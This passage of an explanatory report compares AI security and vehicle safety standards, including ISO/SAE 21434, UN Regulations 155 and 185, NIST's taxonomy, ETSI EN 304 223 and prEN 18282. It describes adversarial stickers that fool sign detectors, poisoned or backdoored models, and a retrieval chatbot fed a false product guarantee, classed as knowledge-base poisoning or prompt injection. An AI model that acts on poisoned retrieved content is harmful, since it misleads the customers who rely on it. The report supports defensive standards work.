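Memory makes the opposite attack easier. If somebody puts up a fake sign that people don't recognise as one, the car only has to detect it once. If the car has a 10% chance of detecting the sign at each of ten independent moments, the attack succeeds 65% of the time. The road tests didn't include fake signs, so the overall rate of 6.67% doesn't cover them. A false stop sign might make a car brake hard in moving traffic.

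These results show a gap in ISO/SAE 21434's feasibility ratings. The stickers took the same time, expertise and equipment to make for every car, so the points method would give every carmaker the same rating, even though the attack's success rate was 100% on one product and zero on another. A carmaker can find out how vulnerable its own product is only by testing it, and ideally by also paying somebody to develop attacks against it.

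### What UN Regulation 155 requires

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but some vehicle cybersecurity rules are binding. In countries that apply the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer must have a system for managing cybersecurity to get type approval for a new vehicle.

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for this management system, which lasts for at most three years. The system must cover development, production and the period after production ends. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then has to assess the risks, introduce proportionate measures and test whether they work. After approval, it must monitor vehicles for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. It must also notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle's cybersecurity, which could include retraining a sign detector.

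The regulation doesn't require carmakers to use ISO/SAE 21434, although the standard seems the obvious choice. A footnote names it, along with ISO 26262 and an early version of ISO 21448, as an example of what the authority's staff should know about.

The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. It concentrates on risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high, though it may test others. If the manufacturer rates the feasibility of sticker attacks as low, the authority is therefore less likely to test for them.

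It is unclear whether altered signs fall under the regulation at all. It defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker interferes with a function of the car, but arguably doesn't threaten a component. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, and altered road signs are not among them. The closest entries are these:

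- *Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source* (6.1). This entry concerns messages, and the prescribed remedy is for the vehicle to verify that they are authentic. A painted metal sign carries no digital signature that a car could check.
- *Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors* (16.3). A camera is a sensor, but a sticker changes what it sees and doesn't interfere with the camera itself.
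- *Manipulation of the information collected by a sensor* (32.1). The wording fits, but the entry is about physical tampering with the vehicle. Its example is a magnet held against a sensor on the gearbox.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk". After the published attacks on commercial cars, a carmaker would struggle to argue that altered signs are irrelevant. But an authority can more easily refuse approval for ignoring a listed threat than for ignoring an unlisted one.

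The regulation's annex lists comparing data from different sources as a remedy for falsified vehicle data such as mileage, but it would also help with signs. A car could check its camera against a map and slow down if the map shows a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect. This wouldn't work for temporary signs at roadworks, which are usually missing from maps. Kühr and colleagues suggest research on signs that also transmit a digital signal, whose security benefits they consider underexplored.

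Poisoned or backdoored models fit the regulation better. The annex lists hardware or software that someone has "engineered to enable an attack", and manufacturers must manage the risks from their suppliers. A carmaker that buys a trained sign detector therefore has to consider whether someone has tampered with it.

The manufacturer's duty to monitor attacks is harder to fulfil for stickers than for break-ins. A break-in may leave unusual messages on the car's internal network. After a sticker attack, the logs would show only that the camera detected no sign, as they would on a road without signs. The manufacturer would have to store the camera's pictures to find out what happened.

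UN experts are working on amendments, but apparently none that address this problem. The proposals of April and May 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, deal mostly with vehicles that several companies build in stages, the approval of single components and the responsibilities of authorities. One British proposal covers companies that operate automated vehicles. Attackers could break into such a company's computers and use them to send commands to its vehicles. None of the summaries mentions altered signs. According to minutes quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, the expert group was still discussing much the same list in September.

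### The new rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted regulations that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global ones for fully autonomous driving. They come in two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. The other version, a "global technical regulation", is also for countries outside that agreement, including the US, Canada and China, which have to put it into their own law.

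Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives the parties six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them, at least 13 of the 62, object. That many objections seem unlikely, because the countries that voted in June agreed unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. A UN official quoted there expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

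The rules impose duties that are not in Regulation 155. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, document a safety case, and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must also monitor and report on the vehicles after sale.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the software company AUTOCRYPT, describes the required level of safety as at least that of a competent human driver. This could matter a great deal for altered signs, because a competent driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it. A vehicle that drives through is less safe in that situation, regardless of who put the stickers there or why. An authority could therefore ask for evidence on such signs without deciding whether they count as a cyber threat.

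In practice, the authorities may treat security and safety separately. AUTOCRYPT, which sells cybersecurity products for vehicles, describes the new rules as consistent with the principles of Regulation 155 and the related regulation on software updates. Proposed reporting guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, one of the car's computers. Altering a road sign does not affect the control unit directly, so a manufacturer might not report it as a cybersecurity threat. A collision caused by the altered sign would presumably still count as a safety incident.

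The new rules could become important for learned components, because the EU's AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law.

### A security problem or one more triggering condition?

Safety engineers could reasonably treat an adversarial sticker as a triggering condition, such as a low sun, that reveals a weakness in the detector. ISO's documents mostly treat it as a matter for security engineers, which is also reasonable.

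The case for a separate security process is that attackers choose when and where to act. Under ISO 21448, a carmaker can drive millions of kilometres and estimate how often a low sun leads to danger. If nobody alters a sign during those drives, the estimated rate of attacks is zero, which could become badly wrong within a week if an attack pattern spreads online. Attackers also search for weak spots and adapt to defences, so safe driving in bad weather is poor evidence that a car can withstand attacks. Security teams are used to dealing with such opponents. They follow new research, take reports from outsiders like Wang and colleagues, and prepare updates for cars already on the road. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have such processes.

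The case for including attacks in the safety argument is that the weakness lies in the detector. Encryption and access control, both standard cybersecurity remedies, can't stop someone from putting a sticker on a sign. The people who can reduce the risk are those who choose the training data, add a second sensor or decide how the car behaves when detection is uncertain. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the same sensitivity to small changes causes dangerous accidental errors and makes attacks possible. If a company leaves attacks to its security department, that department may be able to rate the risk but not reduce it.

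A safety team can measure how often the car misses a sign that carries an adversarial pattern without knowing how many such signs there are, so the lack of a probability is less of an obstacle than it seems. The result is the same kind of figure as a miss rate in low sun. The security team can then judge how likely an attack is and revise that judgement when a new pattern appears. The test result stays valid until someone finds a better attack or the developers retrain the detector.

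Pavlitska and colleagues propose a similar joint procedure. The safety and security teams start from one description of the system. For each weakness of the network, they look for hazards under ISO 26262 and threats under ISO/SAE 21434. This gives them safety and security goals that they can compare. For instance, a network that needs too much computing time may make the vehicle brake too late in ordinary traffic, and an attacker could exploit the same weakness with flickering lights. A lack of explainability is hardly a hazard by itself, but it can help an attacker hide the cause of an error.

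The procedure is still only a proposal, and it was tried out on a general description of a perception system, not on a real car. The ratings in that trial are short verbal judgements. The trial also left out the training pipeline, on the grounds that the network's weaknesses don't directly affect it, although poisoned images would enter through it.

Kühr and colleagues try to connect the two fields through their research results, reviewing 35 papers on robustness as well as the 42 on security. The robustness papers often cover the whole path from the lens to the software but largely ignore attackers. Many of the security papers do consider attackers, but examine only the scene or the model's input. In one of the team's own experiments, high dynamic range imaging, which helps cameras cope with very bright and dark areas in the same picture, reduced the effect of an attack that blinds the camera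 with a strong light. A measure against glare can work against this attack because a torch and the sun disturb the camera in the same way, but it doesn't protect against a sticker.

Joint work also requires security engineers to help make decisions that the track detector's assurance argument left to other experts, such as whether attacks are relevant. To decide that for a car, they would need the test results for altered signs.

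## Do the standards agree, and is there evidence that they work?

NIST's taxonomy, ETSI's EN 304 223 and the draft European standard prEN 18282 all define the main kinds of attack on AI. A company may need all three, for instance if it tests its system against NIST's list, promises a customer that it will follow ETSI's requirements and sells a high-risk system in the EU. The definitions differ enough that the company could record one incident under three names.

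### How the definitions differ

The table paraphrases the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, ETSI and prEN 18282.

| | NIST AI 100-2 | ETSI EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The attacker controls part of the training data | Somebody introduces malicious data into training datasets; a type of adversarial attack | The attacker manipulates training data, or data that the model uses or retrieves while it is answering |
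| Evasion or adversarial attack | *Evasion*: the attacker modifies an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong | No entry for evasion. *Adversarial attack*: an attempt to cause errors or unintended outcomes with specially crafted inputs | *Model evasion*: the attacker "is able to alter correct behaviour" on specific inputs or classes of inputs |
| Confidentiality or privacy attack | *Privacy compromise*: unauthorised access to restricted information, such as training data, weights or a generative system's knowledge base | No general entry. *Model inversion*: the attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs | *Confidentiality attack*: the attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs sensitive information, for instance about training data, parameters or system prompts |

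ETSI's definitions are not fully consistent. ETSI classes data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, and an adversarial attack works through crafted inputs. But ETSI defines "input data" as data for which a system calculates an output, and training data serve a different purpose. Under a strict reading of these definitions, data poisoning is therefore not an adversarial attack.

The definitions also differ on whether an attack has to succeed. Suppose people submit 500 doctored photographs to a face recognition system and three of them produce a false match. All 500 are adversarial attacks under ETSI's definition, because an attempt is enough. Only the three false matches count as model evasion under prEN 18282, and NIST's definition also requires the model to make a mistake. However, prEN 18282 separately defines an "incident" to include events that merely could compromise the system,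 so a provider might still log all 500.

For confidentiality, the standards' terms differ mainly in how much they cover. If a competitor copies a model by sending it thousands of queries, NIST classes this as a privacy compromise and prEN 18282 as a confidentiality attack. ETSI has no matching term, since its term "model inversion" concerns only the training data. The gap is mostly in ETSI's vocabulary, because EN 304 223 requires developers to protect confidential weights and limit attacks through queries.

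### One false guarantee, three records

Suppose the furniture retailer's chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it retrieves relevant product pages from a database and adds them to the model's prompt. Someone at a supplier who is allowed to edit these pages adds a false sentence giving one sofa a 25-year guarantee. The chatbot repeats it to customers, although nobody has changed the model or its training data.

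Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" but list it under indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), not under data poisoning. They cite research in which a single poisoned document served several of an attacker's aims.

Under EN 304 223, the incident could be an adversarial attack if the retailer counts the false sentence as a specially crafted input. It isn't data poisoning, because the sentence is not in a training dataset.

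Under prEN 18282, the false guarantee is data poisoning, because the definition includes retrieved data. The hotel page with hidden instructions is also indirect prompt injection, but the false guarantee probably isn't, because it is a statement, not an instruction. It might also be model evasion, since the chatbot now gives wrong answers to one class of questions.

Two months later, the retailer fine-tunes the model on old conversations, including those about the guarantee. The false statement is now in the training data, so the incident probably counts as data poisoning under all three documents.

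These differences would distort any statistics on attacks. If companies reported 20 attacks on training data and 100 on retrieval databases, there would be 120 cases of data poisoning under prEN 18282 but only 20 under the other two. Data poisoning could then appear to rise sixfold just because companies had switched to the European vocabulary. The retailer could translate its records later if it logged what the attacker changed and whether the model was in training or in use at the time.

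### Do companies know the guidance?

The available surveys are British, which makes them relevant to EN 304 223 because that standard was developed from a British code. IFF Research's *DSIT* (2025), a project summary named after the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers telephone interviews from January and February 2024. It reports that 14% of the businesses that used AI had not considered cybersecurity for it. The department later drew on this work for its code.

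More recently, the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of these, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures for its risks. The two surveys don't show a decline, because considering security is much easier than having measures in place, and some firms in the later survey had not started using AI. The later figure also doesn't show whether the measures followed any standard.

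Companies that sell AI security services know the guidance much better. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), Pye Tait Consulting questioned 50 of the roughly 111 companies in the market.

| AI security providers | British code | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of it | 92% | 86% |
| Know it in detail | 48% | 45% |
| Refer to it when creating or selling services | 50% | 48% |
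| Refer to it when dealing with clients | 16% | 14% |

The third row is more credible because the interviewers asked which guidelines providers use before mentioning either document. The figures for EN 304 223 still look high, since ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, less than two weeks into the survey. Some respondents may have been thinking of ETSI's earlier specification or the British code.

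The sample also isn't statistically representative, and firms with an interest in the guidance were probably more willing to answer. Most importantly, the respondents sell security, so a retailer that builds its own chatbot and never hires a security company wouldn't appear in the survey.

Providers rated the guidance's expected influence on their tools and services at 6.1 out of 10 on average, and the most common answer was 5. Some of those who expected a strong influence already worked as the guidance recommends, so it confirmed their practice rather than changing it. Others found the wording too general to implement. Providers said clients were less interested in secure deployment, maintenance and disposal (6.2 out of 10) than in secure development (7.2), and described services for the end of a system's life as limited or experimental.

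### An audit of three frameworks

Another way to assess guidance is to look for weaknesses in its text. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) does this for three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. None is among the three security documents compared above, and the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were not written as security standards. Madhavan and colleagues chose them partly because organisations use such frameworks as security guides anyway.

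Five researchers read each document line by line and noted every "security concern", meaning a recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They agreed closely on what to count (0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They then rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. A concern rated "likely" (4) and "critical" (3) has a risk score of 12, which counts as high risk. Four industry experts checked a selection, and at least three had to agree with each finding.

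The researchers found 136 concerns. 60 of them were "under-defined processes", where the text leaves out details that a company needs. Others were vague terms, such as NIST's "acceptable limits", which two developers could interpret very differently. The experts corrected some findings. For example, the researchers first thought the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer was unenforceable, but the experts pointed out that a company can document the consultation.

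The best-known results are the "compliance-security gaps" of 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO. Madhavan and colleagues calculated each gap by dividing the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns, so it measures how serious they considered the problems they had found. They describe the gaps as the shares of risks that the frameworks leave unaddressed, but the formula can't show this because they never counted the risks that the frameworks handle well.

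The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts:

| Framework | Concerns | High or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

On the paper's counts, the three frameworks are almost equal and the ranking disappears. (One of its tables also swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI.)

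The real incidents in the paper are weak evidence too, because they predate the guidance. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate the dangers of vague guidance with the 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem and Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay. The ICO's toolkit and ALTAI date from 2020, and NIST's framework dates from 2023.

The audit is still useful as a list of passages to rewrite, and its method would work for the security standards. A reader who applied it to EN 304 223 would probably flag "proportionate" protection for model weights and security updates "where possible". The problem isn't limited to AI, since Madhavan and colleagues cite an audit that found 148 issues in three general digital compliance standards.

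### Do compliant systems suffer fewer attacks?

The surveys and the audit don't count successful attacks, so they can't be used to answer this question. The most direct test would be to give the same security testers the same time and budget to attack the retailer's chatbot before and after the retailer applies ETSI's 13 principles, and compare how many attacks succeed.

Comparing different companies would be easier but less reliable. Companies that adopt a standard early may already have better security teams, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. They may also discover more attacks because they keep logs and read them, which would make the standard look harmful. EN 304 223 is too new to have long-term results.

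Some benefit seems likely, because limiting access, checking hashes and keeping an inventory of models should work for AI systems much as they do for other software. The effect on attacks like prompt injection is harder to predict, because the available defences are unreliable.

### Process requirements without a pass mark

A common criticism is that these documents tell a company what to do but not how secure the result must be. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) makes this criticism of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the machine learning principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Neither has a mechanism to ensure that the same evidence always produces the same security rating. The paper proposes rules that a computer can execute.

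Such rules would work well for simple facts. For example, a program could give a system a poor rating whenever a model file has no published hash. But consistent ratings can still be wrong. If a rule counted adversarial training as sufficient protection, every assessor would rate an adversarially trained model as protected, even if stickers could still fool it.

In reply to the criticism, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies machine learning security, argues that there is no "security meter" for AI and that a good benchmark score doesn't make a model secure. Software engineers faced the same difficulty, and over about 30 years they moved from attacking finished programs to analysing code and design, and then to standards for the development process. *On AI Security*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, called the institute's report "good".

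CEN and CENELEC take a similar position in prEN 18282. One of the draft's principles is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so its measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. Its stated aim is proportionate protection based on evidence and the state of the art.

This is a good argument against a single pass mark for all AI systems, but a weaker one against asking each company to set a demanding mark for its own system and publish the results, so that buyers can compare rival systems on the same test.

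### Slow revision

New attacks can spread within days, while a standard may take years to write and revise. EN 304 223 was already partly out of date when ETSI adopted it. It cites an edition of NIST's taxonomy that NIST had replaced nine months earlier, and it lists the 2022 draft of NIST's risk framework alongside the final version.

ETSI could have avoided the first problem by citing NIST without naming an edition. Under ETSI's rules, a reference that names an edition applies only to that edition, while one without an edition applies to the latest version. Leaving it out would also have let NIST change what ETSI's readers see without ETSI's approval, but that seems a small risk for a list of background reading.

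Standards bodies mostly deal with change by keeping their requirements general. ETSI puts examples into a separate guide, which it can revise without another vote by national bodies. The European draft allows alternative measures and has an annex section on how threats evolve. Ullrich and colleagues recommend that safety assurance for automated vehicles not depend on a particular technology, so that it can cover future inventions.

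This answer makes the lack of a pass mark harder to fix. A requirement that is easy to check, such as blocking 95% of a published list of jailbreaks, would soon go out of date, like any public benchmark. A requirement to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" will never go out of date, but an assessor can hardly check it. A standard could require testing and leave the list of attacks to a separate document that experts update every few months. Somebody would then have to pay for the updates and decide which attacks to include.

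### Company influence

Companies help write rules they will later have to follow, and they may prefer clauses that let them decide how much protection is enough. The consortium behind the robustness part of DIN SPEC 92001 included no trade union or consumer organisation. EN 304 223 lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. That clause doesn't prove company influence, however, because the standard began as a government text and most security standards allow for cost in some way.

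Companies also have different interests. AI security providers would profit from strict requirements, and 51% of those in DSIT's survey said that legislation would encourage them to expand their services. AI developers would save money if requirements were lenient.

CEN and CENELEC reply that anybody can comment during the public enquiry. Standards bodies also need people who know how engineers build and attack these systems, and many of those people work for companies. But the right to comment is more useful to a company with specialist staff than to a small consumer group. In the enquiry on prEN 18282, readers had about two months to assess a 55-page technical draft.

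### Paid access

NIST's taxonomy and EN 304 223 are free to download, but ISO, CEN and CENELEC sell most of their standards, usually through national bodies. The free sample of prEN 18282 ends partway through the definitions, before the first requirement. A job applicant who suspects that a screening system is easy to manipulate would have to buy the standard to find out what the system's provider should have tested.

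The EU Court of Justice ruled on paid access to standards in March 2024 (case C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that decision, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

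The ruling concerns access to documents the Commission holds. It didn't abolish copyright in standards or require standards bodies to put their catalogues online for free. Its reasoning should cover EN 18286, the AI Act standard on quality management, and prEN 18282 once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 are not harmonised standards under the AI Act, so the ruling does little to help someone who wants to know how a carmaker should have protected a sign detector.

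Standards bodies defend paid access mainly by arguing that sales help fund drafting, meetings and maintenance. Without this income, somebody else would have to cover the costs. ETSI's members pay for much of its work, and the companies in a DIN SPEC consortium share its costs. Both arrangements make free publication possible, but they could also give the paying companies more influence. Public funding would avoid this but shift the cost to taxpayers.
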